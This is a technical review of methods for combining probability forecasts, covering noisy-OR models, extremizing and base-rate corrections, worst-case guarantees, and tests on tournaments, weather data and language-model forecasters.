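Suppose flammable material and a spark are each present with probability 0.1, independently, and start a fire with probability 0.9 when they meet. The base rate of fire is then 0.009, and knowing only that one of the two is present raises the probability to 0.09. Multiplying the two single-source probabilities and dividing by the base rate gives 0.09 × 0.09 / 0.009 = 0.9. From the same three figures, the noisy-OR rule gives 0.16, the multiplicative pool gives 0.52, and an average gives 0.09.

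A noisy-OR also cannot represent causes that block each other, because adding a cause never lowers the probability of the event. An acid and an alkali can each burn skin, but they may neutralise each other. If each burns with probability 0.8 on its own, a noisy-OR gives a 0.96 probability of a burn when both are present. Woudenberg, Van Der Gaag and Rademaker (2015), in *An intercausal cancellation model for Bayesian-network engineering*, offer a model for causes that cancel out.

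A source that always lowers the probability is easier to handle. Vomlel (2015), in *Generalizations of the Noisy-Or Model*, reverses the source's values so that its absence counts as the cause. This doesn't help with the acid, which raises the chance of a burn when alkali is absent and lowers it when alkali is present.

Drużdżel's slides combine several roles in one formula, the DeMorgan gate. In their example, flu and pneumonia can cause a fever, aspirin can suppress it, and the patient has to be alive to have one. The body's temperature regulation is a barrier, meaning its failure acts as a further cause. Someone still has to decide which role each source plays, and the formula cannot represent a source whose role depends on the others.

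### How often real tables fit

The noisy-MAX extends the noisy-OR to effects with more than two levels. Each cause produces its own level, and the highest becomes the outcome. *Knowledge representation and diagnostic inference using Bayesian networks in the medical discourse* (2019) gives the formula, in which the probability that the outcome is at most a given level is the product of the probabilities that each cause's level is at most that level. If one disorder causes severe damage to a root with probability 0.3 and another with probability 0.1, the damage stays below severe with probability 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63. Under this rule, two moderate effects never add up to a severe one, which will be wrong for some kinds of damage.

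Henrion compared two more of the pathologist's tables with versions built from fewer judgements. For the loss of fine root hairs, which three disorders can cause at various levels, the shorter version needed 5 judgements instead of 18. The largest difference between the two tables was 0.15 and the standard deviation was 0.06. The two versions of a table for tissue damage, with four levels, were also very similar. These comparisons involve one expert on one subject, and they show that the model can reproduce that expert's judgements, which may differ from how apple trees behave.

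Zagorecki and Druzdzel (2013), in *Knowledge Engineering for Bayesian Networks*, wrote an algorithm to find the noisy-MAX model closest to each table in three existing networks: Alarm (patient monitoring), Hailfinder (severe weather forecasting) and Hepar II (liver disorder diagnosis). The model fitted well for as many as 50% of the tables in two of the networks. This held for both tables supplied by experts and tables learned from data. That is a high rate for a model with so few parameters, though at least half the tables had no good fit.

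Vomlel and Tichavský (2014), in *On tensor rank of conditional probability tables in Bayesian networks*, applied a looser test to a larger sample. For all 492 tables with three or more parents in 15 networks, they counted how many simple products had to be added together to reproduce each table. A noisy-OR needs two, one for the constant 1 and one for the product of failures. About 40% of the tables matched a sum of two products to within 0.001 in every entry, while tables of random numbers did not. But a noisy-AND also needs only two products, as do many tables that are neither, so 40% is closer to an upper limit on the share of noisy-ORs than to an estimate of it.

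Both surveys examined finished networks. Sharma, Liao and colleagues (2020) instead learned networks from data in *A Score-and-Search Approach to Learning Bayesian Networks with Noisy-OR Relations*. Their program chose either a full table or a noisy-OR for each variable, using a score that rose with better fit and fell with extra parameters. Of 16 standard datasets, the program solved 13 within its time limit and chose noisy-ORs in 9. In the hepatitis data, it chose noisy-ORs for 10 of the 20 variables.

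All nine datasets have 1,000 records or fewer, and the three larger datasets that the program solved produced no noisy-ORs. With few records, a full table has many entries to estimate from almost no data, so a simpler model can be selected even if it is wrong.

Sharma and colleagues also generated data from seven known networks and measured how well the learned versions answered queries. With 1,000 records, allowing noisy-ORs made little difference in five networks. In the remaining two, the median relative error fell from 1.00 to 0.26 in one and rose from 0.01 to 0.68 in the other.

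Even when the noisy-OR rule fits a table poorly, the network's answers may not change much. *An Empirical Study of the Use of the Noisy-Or Model* (2010) describes a noisy-OR version of a hand-built network that performed no worse than the original on real-life data. Woudenberg and van der Gaag (2015), in *Propagation effects of model-calculated probability values in Bayesian networks*, found by analysis that careless use of the model can make a network's output poorly calibrated, but that using it is sometimes harmless even when its assumptions are false. The effect depends on how errors in one table spread through the rest of the network.

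Vomlel compared the noisy-OR with logistic regression at deciding whether a Reuters news story belonged to a given topic. Logistic regression adds a contribution to the log-odds from each source. When the sources were the presence or absence of particular words, it was more accurate on most of the eight topics, though never by much more than two percentage points. It is also the more natural model for this task, because the words in a story are effects of its topic, not causes.

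### Which rule is exact for which sources

In this table, p₁ and p₂ are the single-source probabilities and b is the base rate. The last column applies each rule to the original alarm after a burglary and a riot, where the correct probability is 0.9.

| Rule | Exact when | Alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | neither source adds anything to the other | 0.675 (equal weights) |
| p₁ + p₂ − b | the sources are independent and their effects on the probability add | 1.224 |
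| Multiplicative pool | the sources are independent given the event, and also given its absence | 0.97 |
| Upco | the same, and the base rate is one half | 0.83 |
| Noisy-OR rule, 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)/(1 − b) | the sources are independent, and also independent given the event's absence | 0.9 |
| Noisy-AND rule, p₁p₂/b | the sources are independent, and also independent given the event | 3.47 |

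## Averaging first and making the result more extreme afterwards

Each rule in the last table is exact under its own assumption about the sources, but a forecaster often doesn't know which assumption holds. A panel of analysts may have read mostly the same reports or mostly different ones. A common compromise is to average their probabilities and then move the result further out, which is called extremizing. The simplest way is to use the earlier formula with a total weight above one:

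pooled probability = b + d × (average − b)

Here b is the base rate, and the total weight, d, is called the extremizing factor. With two sources, d should be 1 if both have the same information and 2 if they are independent and their effects add. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (Satopää and Ungar, 2015) proposes a linear correction of this kind because a weighted average does not combine the forecasters' information.

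Neyman and Roughgarden give an example in which a factor between 1 and 2 is exactly right. A coin's chance of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and two people each see a different flip land heads. Each puts the probability of heads on the next flip at 2/3, but someone who saw both flips would put it at 3/4. A factor of 1.5 gives 1/2 + 1.5 × 1/6 = 3/4. This factor is also right if both saw tails, or if one saw heads and the other tails.

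### Three transformations

The linear form can give a probability above 1, so forecasters often use curved transformations instead. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2019) describes three. The examples below apply each one to the alarm's probabilities of 0.81 and 0.54, which average 0.675.

The first, from a 2014 paper by Satopää and others, multiplies the average log-odds by a factor a:

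pooled log-odds = a × (average of the sources' log-odds)

The average log-odds are 0.805. With a = 1.5 they become 1.208, a probability of 0.77. Setting a to 1 gives a geometric pool with equal weights, and setting it to the number of sources gives Upco.

The second takes the ordinary average p and applies an equation that Karmarkar published in 1978:

pooled probability = pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

This raises the odds of the average to the power a. With a = 1.5, odds of 2.08 become 2.99, a probability of 0.75.

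The third is Ranjan and Gneiting's beta-transformed linear pool. Its result is the probability that a variable with a beta distribution falls below the average p. The distribution has two parameters, α and β. If both are 2, the formula is

pooled probability = 3p² − 2p³

which again turns 0.675 into 0.75. Lichtendahl and colleagues point out that the second and third transformations are almost identical when fitted to the same data.

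The log-odds version behaves differently from Karmarkar's equation when one forecaster is very confident. Suppose one forecaster stays at 0.5 while the other moves from 0.99 to 0.999. With a = 1.5, Karmarkar's equation raises the pooled probability only from 0.833 to 0.838, but the log-odds version raises it from 0.969 to 0.994. If the base rate is one half and the forecaster at 0.5 has no evidence, the correct probability moves from 0.99 to 0.999. In the Bayesian model that Lichtendahl and colleagues use, negatively correlated information produces a response like that of Karmarkar's equation. They consider such correlation rare, so they question transformations with this shape.

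### The starting point

As used above, all three transformations leave a probability of one half unchanged and move every other probability away from it. This is appropriate only if the base rate is one half. Suppose an event has a base rate of 5% and two forecasters both say 30%. Each has evidence that raised the probability sixfold, so the two reports together should support more than 30%, unless both rely on the same evidence. But extremizing from one half with a = 1.5 lowers the forecast to 22%.

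The remedy is to measure the departure from the base rate, as in Bordley's rule with equal weights:

pooled log-odds = base-rate log-odds + a × (average log-odds − base-rate log-odds)

With a = 1.5, the two forecasts now give 55%. With a = 2, the formula is the multiplicative pool, which gives 78%.

Lichtendahl and colleagues define extremizing this way. In Phoenix, Arizona, where it rains on about 10% of days, they would call a 40% forecast of rain more extreme than a 30% forecast, although 40% is closer to one half.

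The alarm, whose base rate is 0.126, shows how much the starting point matters. The next table applies each transformation to the equal-weight average. The middle two raise odds to the power 1.5, one using one half as the starting point and the other using the base rate. The last is a beta transformation with α = 2 and β = 4. Unequal parameters move the point that the transformation leaves unchanged, here to 0.13.

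| Case | True probability | Average | From one half | From the base rate | Beta, α = 2, β = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burglary and riot | 0.9 | 0.675 | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| Burglary only | 0.8 | 0.445 | 0.42 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| Riot only | 0.5 | 0.295 | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| Neither | 0 | 0.065 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Mean squared error over all nights | | 0.019 | 0.021 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

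Pushing the average away from one half is worse overall than leaving it alone, because it moves the forecast the wrong way whenever only one cause is present. Pushing the average away from the base rate cuts the error by more than three quarters.

The right starting point also depends on whether the forecasters have used the base rate themselves. Kong, Wang and Wang (2024), in *The Surprising Benefits of Base Rate Neglect in Robust Aggregation*, describe a disease that affects 15% of people and a test that is 80% accurate. After a positive result, the probability of disease is 41%, but many people say 80% because they ignore how rare the disease is. If two doctors run separate tests with conditionally independent errors and both results are positive, the correct probability is 74%. The next table shows the result of multiplying the doctors' odds together, which is the same as extremizing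 from one half with a factor of 2.

| Weight each doctor gives the base-rate log-odds | Each doctor's report | Extremized from one half |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 41% | 33% |
| Half | 63% | 74% |
| None | 80% | 94% |

Two doctors who each give the base rate half its proper weight together count it once, so the product of their odds is correct. Kong and colleagues measure a rule's loss as its extra expected squared error compared with someone who knows everything. For conditionally independent sources and an unknown base rate, they find a rule with almost no worst-case loss when both experts give the base rate half its proper weight. If both use it correctly, every rule has a worst-case loss of at least 0.0225.

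A forecaster with a long record can estimate the starting point instead of choosing it. Powell, Satopää and colleagues note in *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean* that the linear form is a straight line, so ordinary regression of past outcomes on past averages can estimate its slope and intercept. For example, a slope of 1.5 and an intercept of −0.05 imply a starting point of 0.1, since −0.05 + 1.5 × 0.1 = 0.1. But a single line gives a single starting point, which will be wrong for many events if some have a base rate of 5% and others 50%.

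Extremizing the average also discards everything about the forecasts except their average. Ten forecasters who all say 0.36 produce the same result as nine who say 0.3 and one who says 0.9, even though the one who disagrees may know something important. Powell and colleagues add a term that measures how lopsided the forecasts are. Past data determine whether this term moves the result towards the minority or away from it.

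### The partial-information model

The partial-information model of Satopää and colleagues derives the factor from what the forecasters know, instead of leaving it to be chosen or fitted. In this model, the pool of information described earlier consists of many tiny pieces of evidence, some for the event and some against it. The event happens if the pieces add up to more than zero, which makes the base rate one half. Each forecaster sees the sum of some of the pieces and reports the correct probability given that sum. The sums follow normal distributions, scaled so that the sum of the whole pool has a variance of 1, so someone who sees 30% of the pool sees a sum with a variance of 0.3.

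Suppose two forecasters each see a different 30% of the pool, and both report 0.7. The pooled probability follows in three steps:

1. For each forecaster, the unseen 70% of the pool has a standard deviation of √0.7 = 0.84. A probability of 0.7 means that the forecaster's sum is 0.52 of these standard deviations above zero, so the sum is 0.44.
2. Together the two sums make 0.88. Now only 40% of the pool is unseen, with a standard deviation of √0.4 = 0.63.
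3. The combined sum is 0.88 / 0.63 = 1.39 standard deviations above zero, which corresponds to a probability of 0.92.

The pooled probability is more extreme because there is more evidence in favor of the event and less unseen evidence that could outweigh it. If each forecaster had seen a different half of the pool, the two sums together would have determined the outcome.

Overlap weakens both effects. Let δ be the share of the pool that each of n forecasters sees, and let λ be the fraction of that share which any two have in common. The model converts each report into standard deviations, as in step 1, takes the average and multiplies it by

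γ × √(1 − δ) / √(1 − γδ), where γ = n / (1 + (n − 1)λ)

Here γ is the total weight from the section on dependence, and the square roots account for the smaller amount of unseen evidence. For two forecasters who each see 30% of the pool and report 0.7, the results are:

| Fraction in common | Factor | Pooled probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.65 | 0.92 |
| 1/4 | 1.86 | 0.83 |
| 1/2 | 1.44 | 0.77 |
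| 3/4 | 1.18 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.70 |

These are the best answers for someone who sees only the reports. As with the bent coin, someone who saw the evidence itself could reach a different probability. Satopää and colleagues prove that when the forecasters have different information, the correct probability given all their evidence is more likely than not to be more extreme than their average, measured in standard deviations. In the example with half the information in common, this happens about 74% of the time. In the other 26% of cases, any extremizing moves the forecast the wrong way.

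The model's prediction about expertise is harder to test. If the fraction in common stays at one half, better-informed forecasters should need more extremizing. Two who each see 10% of the pool need a factor of 1.36, and two who each see 60% need 1.89. Yet in the Good Judgment Project's data, Satopää and colleagues report that forecasters who rated their own expertise more highly seemed to need less. They explain this by saying that experts also share more of their information. This is plausible, but the opposite result could also have fit the model, so the finding gives it little support.

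### Noise in the forecasts

Unlike the forecasters in this model, real forecasters make mistakes, which are a second reason to extremize an average. Baron, Mellers and colleagues explain in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (2014) that random errors near the ends of the probability scale pull the average towards the middle, because there is more room for error on one side than the other.

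Suppose everyone on a panel has the same evidence, which supports a probability of 0.9, or odds of 9. One third of the panel report the correct odds, one third report four times those odds, and one third report a quarter of those odds. Their probabilities are 0.9, 0.97 and 0.69, which average 0.86. The average is too low because the errors cancel in log-odds but not in probabilities. Karmarkar's equation with a factor of 1.24 would restore it to 0.9. The median and the average log-odds already correspond to 0.9, so extremizing them would introduce an error.

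By contrast, three forecasters might all say 0.6 because each has different evidence. Taking the mean, taking the median and averaging the log-odds all give a probability of 0.6, which is too low. If the base rate is one half and the evidence is conditionally independent, the correct probability is 0.77. Baron and colleagues attribute this to individual ignorance, since each forecaster allows for evidence that they have not seen but others on the panel may have.

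The median can therefore help separate the two reasons, at least in principle. The extremizing the median needs reflects the forecasters' individual ignorance, and any extra extremizing the mean needs reflects noise. *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2022) uses a related model, which separates bias, information and noise, to study a wide range of pooling methods.

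### When to move the average the other way

Sometimes the correct probability is closer to the base rate than the average is. Lichtendahl and colleagues call a correction in that direction anti-extremizing and show that shared information can make it necessary.

In one of their examples, two experts want to predict whether a borrower will default. Beforehand, the default rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, so the base rate is 1/2. Each expert has seen what happened to two earlier borrowers, only one of whom is known to both experts. The first expert saw two defaults and reports 3/4, while the second saw one default and reports 1/2.

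Both of the first expert's borrowers defaulted, so the shared borrower must have defaulted and the second expert's other borrower must have repaid. Together the experts have seen two defaults among three borrowers, which gives a probability of 3/5. The average of their reports is 0.625, which is too high because it counts the shared default twice and the repayment once. If the experts had seen four different borrowers and given the same reports, they would have seen three defaults. The correct probability would be 0.67, and the average would need to be made more extreme.

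Anti-extremizing can also be right when no information is shared. In another of their models, experts predict whether a new product will make a profit, and the base rate is 0.19. If one expert says 0.36 and the other says 0.10, the correct probability under the model's assumptions is 0.21. The multiplicative pool gives this value, but the average is 0.23. The first report multiplies the odds of a profit by about 2.4 and the second divides them by about 2.1, so the two reports nearly cancel. Averaging the probabilities gives the low report too little weight because 0.10 is closer to 0.19 than 0.36 is.

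Extremizing also makes matters worse if forecasters are already overconfident, for example if events they put at 90% happen only 75% of the time. Lichtendahl and colleagues recommend correcting each forecaster's reports first, so that 90% becomes 75%, and then combining them.

### Worst-case guarantees

A forum post, *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, objects that extremizing adds a free parameter, the extremizing factor. Neyman and Roughgarden offer a way to choose it without data, by finding the factor that does best in the worst case. They score a rule by how much it reduces the expected squared error compared with always reporting the base rate, as a percentage of the reduction that someone with all the forecasters' evidence would achieve.

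Two cases show why the best factor is a compromise. Suppose the quantity to forecast is the sum of two signals, one seen by each forecaster. If the signals are independent, the right factor is 2. If they are always identical, each forecaster already knows the total and the right factor is 1. Someone who doesn't know which case applies could choose any of these:

| Factor | Score if independent | Score if identical |
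|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 100% |
| 4/3 | 89% | 89% |
| 2 | 100% | 0% |

The full result covers every situation that satisfies a condition called projective substitutes. The condition concerns any two groups of forecasters, where the first tries to predict the probability that the second would give after pooling its evidence. If both groups learn what one more forecaster knows, the first group's prediction must not get worse on average. This excludes the earlier two-coin example, in which neither coin is informative until we see the other.

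The proof uses the fact that the squared error of an average of two forecasts equals the average of their squared errors minus a quarter of the squared difference between them. Under the condition, forecasts that fall well short of the pooled evidence must also tend to differ from each other, so averaging removes a good part of their error. The guaranteed scores are:

| Number of forecasters | Plain average | Extremized average | Extremizing factor |
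|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 70.6% | 76.0% | 1.29 |
| 3 | 52.0% | 59.6% | 1.42 |
| 5 | 33.6% | 41.2% | 1.53 |
| 7 | 24.8% | 31.4% | 1.58 |

The factor never exceeds √3, or about 1.73, however many forecasters there are. A larger factor would do better when their information is independent but much worse when it is nearly the same.

For two forecasters, no rule can guarantee more than 76.0%, even if it also uses how often each pair of reports occurs, because the reports and their frequencies do not determine the one free number, m. Without the base rate, no rule can guarantee more than the plain average's 70.6%. For example, if two forecasters both say 30%, the base rate might be 30% and neither might have any evidence. Any answer other than 30% would then be worse.

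With a long record, a forecaster could instead learn which sources to trust. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2022) gives a method for learning the weights in an average of log-odds. If the sources are calibrated, the method's average loss approaches that of the best fixed weights. But these weights sum to one, so the guarantee does not cover an extremizing factor.

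The guarantee for extremized averages does not cover the original alarm, but a factor of 1.29 still works reasonably well for it. The next table gives mean squared errors over all nights for the alarm with independent causes and the alarm with strongly dependent causes. With strongly dependent causes, the linear form gives a probability of 1.10 when both causes are present and −0.02 when neither is, so the table replaces these with 1 and 0.

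| | Plain average | Extremized average, factor 1.29 | Multiplicative pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent causes | 0.019 | 0.010 | 0.005 |
| Dependent causes | 0.0014 | 0.0015 | 0.0030 |

Extremizing almost halves the average's error when the causes are independent and adds very little when they are dependent.

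## How the rules perform on real and simulated forecasts

We can compare each rule with the correct joint probability for the alarm, but nobody knows that probability for most real events, so researchers compare forecasts with what happened. The usual measure is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

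Even the best rule scores above zero, because the sources leave some uncertainty. If p is the pooled probability and q is the correct joint probability, then

expected Brier score = E[(p − q)²] + E[q(1 − q)]

The second term is the same for every rule. For the alarm with independent causes, the correct joint probability scores 0.038 and the equal-weight average scores 0.057. The gap of 0.019 is the average's mean squared error from the earlier sections.

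### Simulated data

Allard and colleagues compared the rules on four simulations. In the first, three independent and equally important quantities decide the event, and each of two sources reveals one of them. In the second, the rules estimate the probability that a quantity at one location is far below a threshold, given that it is below the threshold at three locations equally far away. In the third, spheres are scattered through a cube, and the rules estimate the probability that a point lies in a gap between them, given whether each of four nearby points does. The fourth has three possible outcomes, such as types of rock. Each simulation has between 10,000 and 50,000 cases, and the table gives Brier scores.

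| Simulation | One source | Average | Beta-transformed average | Multiplicative pool | Fitted log-linear pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two independent sources | 0.1973 | 0.1705 | 0.1362 | 0.1391 | 0.1353 |
| Three locations | 0.1943 | 0.1943 | 0.1932 | 0.1974 | 0.1931 |
| Four nearby points | 0.0892 | 0.0774 | 0.0575 | 0.0433 | 0.0416 |
| Three outcomes | – | 0.2219 | 0.2187 | 0.2736 | 0.1890 |

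In the first simulation, the correct joint probability scores 0.1352, and the average scores 0.035 worse. Allard and colleagues attribute about 95% of this gap to miscalibration, which they separate from the rest of each score. A transformation can repair miscalibration, so the beta-transformed average comes within 0.001 of the best possible score.

With four nearby points, the beta transformation closes a little over half the gap between the average and the fitted log-linear pool. The rest remains because averaging has discarded information. For example, reports of 0.99 and 0.5 have the same average as two reports of 0.745, so any transformation of the average gives both pairs the same probability. If the base rate is one half and the sources are conditionally independent, the correct probability is 0.99 for the first pair and 0.90 for the second.

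In the first simulation, the fitted weights are 1.46 on each source, for a total of 2.92, compared with 2 for the multiplicative pool. The partial-information model predicts a similar factor, 2.83 on its own scale, because each source has a third of the available information and the two don't overlap. The multiplicative pool's forecasts are not extreme enough here because the sources are independent but not conditionally independent.

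The rules differ much less in the second simulation. All three locations always give the same probability, so their average is no better than one alone. The fitted total weight is 2.25, less than the multiplicative pool's 3. The multiplicative pool has a worse Brier score than a single source but a better logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to the actual outcome. The correct joint probability has a Brier score of 0.1935, slightly worse than two of the rules, so gaps of 0.0004 are due to chance.

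Allard and colleagues recommend the log-linear pool with fitted weights, and call the multiplicative pool acceptable when there are no data for fitting. The last row of the table is a reason for caution about using the multiplicative pool even then. With three outcomes, it often gave probabilities very close to 0 or 1 and scored much worse than averaging did.

These tests show how each rule performs when the dependence between sources is stable and there are thousands of past cases to learn it from. Few forecasters of elections or wars have either stable dependence or that many past cases.

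### Temperatures and share prices

Gneiting and Ranjan tested similar rules on real data, though for quantities instead of yes/no events. They used two-day-ahead forecasts of the maximum temperature at Seattle-Tacoma Airport from eight runs of a weather model. Each run started from different data, supplied by one of seven weather centres. They turned each run into a normal distribution, fitted the pooling rules on 500 days and tested them on the following 559. The score is the logarithm of the forecast's probability density at the actual temperature, so higher is better.

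| Forecast | Temperature, test score | Share prices, test score |
|---|---|---|
| Best single forecast | −2.041 | 3.458 |
| Linear pool | −2.010 | 3.469 |
| Beta-transformed linear pool | −1.960 | 3.470 |

For temperature, transforming the average improved the forecasts more than averaging had. The transformed pool scored 0.05 better than the linear pool, which means it assigned about 5% more density to the actual temperature on a typical day. As the theory predicts, the linear pool was too wide, with a standard deviation of about 2.15 degrees, compared with 1.77 after the transformation.

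The linear pool gave a weight of 0.39 to one run and zero to another that used data from the same American weather centre. Gneiting and Ranjan explain that the two were highly correlated, so the better one received the other's weight as well.

A plain weighted average can do nearly as well if its input distributions are narrower. Bayesian model averaging, the method of Raftery and colleagues, scored −1.963 on the same days. It fits the weights and the width of the distributions together, which gave a standard deviation of 1.57 degrees, compared with about 2 when the distributions were fitted separately. Each distribution is then too narrow on its own, but the disagreement between them widens the mixture to about the right size.

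The share-price test used daily returns on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. One forecast modelled daily changes in volatility, and the other modelled how each day's return depends on the previous day's. Gneiting and Ranjan fitted the rules to data up to 1978 and tested them on 4,298 later days. The beta transformation gained almost nothing because the linear pool had put 82% of its weight on the volatility forecast, and an average dominated by one input has little extra width to remove. A single model that included both effects scored 3.473, slightly above every pool.

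Gneiting and Ranjan also simulated three forecasters who share one piece of information and each have another of their own. On 500 new cases, the best forecaster scored −1.992, the linear pool −1.922 and the beta-transformed pool −1.886. The transformation narrows the pooled forecast but leaves its centre almost at the average. The forecasters' means have a correlation of about one half, so by the earlier formula their weights should add up to 1.5, which would move the centre too. A normal distribution centred on that weighted sum of the means would score about −1.78, so narrowing the pooled forecast captures only part of the information in the three forecasts.

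### Forecasting tournaments

The best-known evidence for extremizing comes from the geopolitical forecasting tournament run by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. Satopää and colleagues cite several studies from 2014 in which extremizing improved the average forecasts of the Good Judgment Project. Their own test used 44 super-forecasters and 123 events from the tournament's second year, such as whether France would withdraw at least 500 troops from Mali by a certain date. Each event had 17 to 34 forecasts.

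| Rule | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Always the share of events that occurred (19%) | 0.152 |
| Average probability | 0.132 |
| Average log-odds | 0.128 |
| Partial-information model | 0.123 |

Without using any past outcomes, the partial-information model gave forecasts that were better calibrated and more informative than the average, and its score was about 7% lower.

This result is encouraging, but 123 events is a small sample. The model's lead of 0.005 over the average of log-odds comes to 0.6 in total squared error, less than the 0.9 added by a single event that happens after a forecast of 5%. The tournament also published a leader-board of the top 20 forecasters, and Satopää and colleagues note that competing for rank can remove the incentive to report honestly. If forecasters exaggerated to win, extremizing would look less useful than it is for honest forecasts.

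If noise in the forecasts pulls the average towards the middle, as Baron and colleagues explain, the median should do better. *AIA Forecaster*, a technical report on a forecasting system, gives figures for 498 questions from ForecastBench, a benchmark that collects questions from prediction markets and other public sources. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) compares a survey of the general public, with about 49 answers per question, to a survey of super-forecasters, with about eight:

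| Group | Mean forecast | Median forecast |
|---|---|---|
| General public | 0.1586 | 0.1450 |
| Super-forecasters | 0.1123 | 0.1110 |

The gap is ten times as large for the public. This fits the noise explanation, since careless answers are presumably more common in a public survey. A factor fitted to the public's mean would therefore mostly correct for noise, and would be too strong for a group of experts with the same overlap in information.

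Users of the forecasting site Metaculus have compared the rules on its questions. Jaime Sevilla's forum post *My current best guess on how to aggregate forecasts* recommends averaging log-odds by default, because this beat the mean and the median in the two large comparisons Sevilla knew of. In a 1978 experiment by Seaver, the mean and the average of log-odds performed about equally well. Sevilla suspects that those forecasts were in a range where the two rules give similar answers.

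That explanation is plausible. For forecasts of 0.4 and 0.6, both rules give 0.5. For 0.01 and 0.3, the mean is 0.155, while averaging the log-odds gives 0.06. We therefore cannot learn much about which rule is better from a set of questions with few extreme forecasts.

According to the post, the weight each forecast gets seems to matter much more than the formula that combines them, a point most comparisons of formulas leave out. Weighting by recency and by the forecaster's track record worked well in at least some cases. A forecast made yesterday may already reflect all the information in last month's forecasts, in which case the older ones deserve little or no weight under any rule.

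### Groups of language models

Language models are trained on much of the same text, so their forecasts probably share more information than those of people with different backgrounds. If so, their pooled forecasts should need less extremizing. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Aitchison and others that found that forecasts from leading models can be highly correlated, and that weaker but more distinctive models can add more to a group.

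Peng and colleagues tested 70 language-model forecasters on ForecastBench. They formed 16 overlapping groups, each with more than 1,000 questions that all its members had answered. Within each group they set aside the strongest model and pooled every pair of the others, 1,121 pairs in all. They fitted weights on half the questions and scored the pools on the other half.

| Rule | Pairs at least as good as the strongest model | Pairs at least as good as both members |
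|---|---|---|
| Linear, fitted weights | 28.1% | 95.7% |
| Log-odds, fitted weights | 7.5% | 91.2% |
| Average probability | 6.2% | 65.7% |
| Average log-odds | 4.6% | 61.5% |

The linear pool's weights did not have to sum to one, which may explain why its lead appears to contradict the simulations. In 9 of the 16 groups, the weights of the best linear pair sum to 0.81 or less. Such a pool lowers every probability, which helps if the models assign too much probability to "yes". The log-odds pool had no base-rate term, so small weights could only move its forecasts towards one half. The test therefore reflects how each pool corrects bias as much as how it combines evidence.

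The weights on log-odds are more informative about extremizing. For the best log-odds pair in each group, the weights sum to between 0.76 and 1.58, with a median of 1.01. Two calibrated and conditionally independent models would need weights that sum to 2. In a second set of nine groups, each with more than 4,000 shared questions, every sum is between 0.65 and 0.85, so the fitted rule pulls the forecasts towards one half.

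Adding models made little difference. At least one pair matched or beat the strongest model in 11 of the 16 groups, compared with 12 groups for sets of three and 11 for sets of four or five. The earlier formula gives the same pattern for highly correlated sources.

Peng and colleagues also checked whether recalibrating a single model would do as well as pooling. The best recalibrated model matched the best pair in only 2 of the 16 groups. This supports pooling, but less strongly than it seems to, because they chose both the best pair and the best single model by their scores on the test questions. A group of 18 models has 136 pairs to choose from but only 17 single models, so a good score by chance is more likely among the pairs.

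#### When the models know very little

Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, asked 15 language models without internet access questions from Manifold Markets, a play-money prediction market. For 94 of the questions, the answer became known only after all the models' training had ended, so no model could have memorised it.

| Rule | Brier score on the 94 questions |
|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.250 |
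| Average of all 15 models | 0.313 |
| Median of all 15 models | 0.343 |
| Neural network trained on earlier questions | 0.264 |
| Logistic regression trained on earlier questions | 0.241 |

Averaging log-odds did worse than the median. Among the ten larger models, it scored 0.360, while the plain average scored 0.312. The models were confident and often wrong, and the average of log-odds preserves more of that confidence.

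Extremizing would have made the forecasts even worse, because the average contained no evidence to strengthen. In pairs of one event that happened and one that didn't, the average gave the event that happened the higher probability 49.8% of the time, no better than a coin toss.

Douven attributes the success of logistic regression to diversity, because it gave larger weights to models whose errors differed from the others', whether or not those models were accurate. That is probably part of the explanation, since the regression did rank events somewhat better than chance. But avoiding extreme probabilities also helps. Douven found a formula that uses only two models and scores 0.243, almost as well as the regression. It subtracts one model's probability from the other's and converts the difference to a probability as if it were log-odds. Since the difference is always between −1 and 1, the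 formula can only give probabilities between 27% and 73%, which may account for much of its advantage over the average.

#### Extremizing a group of models

*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) tests extremizing by taking the average forecast of a group of language models and multiplying its log-odds by √3 (about 1.73), which turns 80% into 92%. This made the forecasts less accurate, raising the Brier score by 1.7%, from 0.1517 to 0.1542. It also made them less consistent. The probabilities of an event and its opposite should sum to 1, and the squared error in that sum rose by 61%.

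Neyman and Roughgarden proved guarantees for factors up to √3, the factor used in this test, but their factors multiply the difference between a probability and the base rate. The test multiplied log-odds measured from one half, which their guarantees do not cover. It also tried only one factor, so a smaller one might have helped.

*AIA Forecaster* reaches the opposite conclusion, describing Platt scaling as essential for the best performance of its own system, which searches the web before it forecasts. Platt scaling multiplies log-odds by one number and adds another, and the paper shows that some forms of extremizing are equivalent to it. The paper says scaling is needed because language models give probabilities too close to 50% even when the evidence is strong, and changing the models' instructions did little to fix this.

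These results are compatible if the two groups of forecasts had different faults. Extremizing corrects underconfident forecasts even when they all rest on the same evidence, but it makes forecasts worse when they are already confident enough.

Pooling several runs of one model is an extreme case of shared information. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) finds that averaging log-odds across runs does not consistently beat averaging probabilities. It still favors log-odds on ForecastBench, partly because of failed runs, which the system records as forecasts of 50% (log-odds of zero). If nine runs forecast 95% and one fails, averaging probabilities gives 90.5% and averaging log-odds gives 93.4%, an advantage in handling errors rather than in combining evidence.

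Combining forecasts does help when they contain separate information. On 1,610 questions from busy prediction markets, the AIA system was less accurate than the market price, with a Brier score of 0.1258 against 0.1106. A combination of the two still did better than the market alone, so the system's forecasts must have contained information that the price did not.

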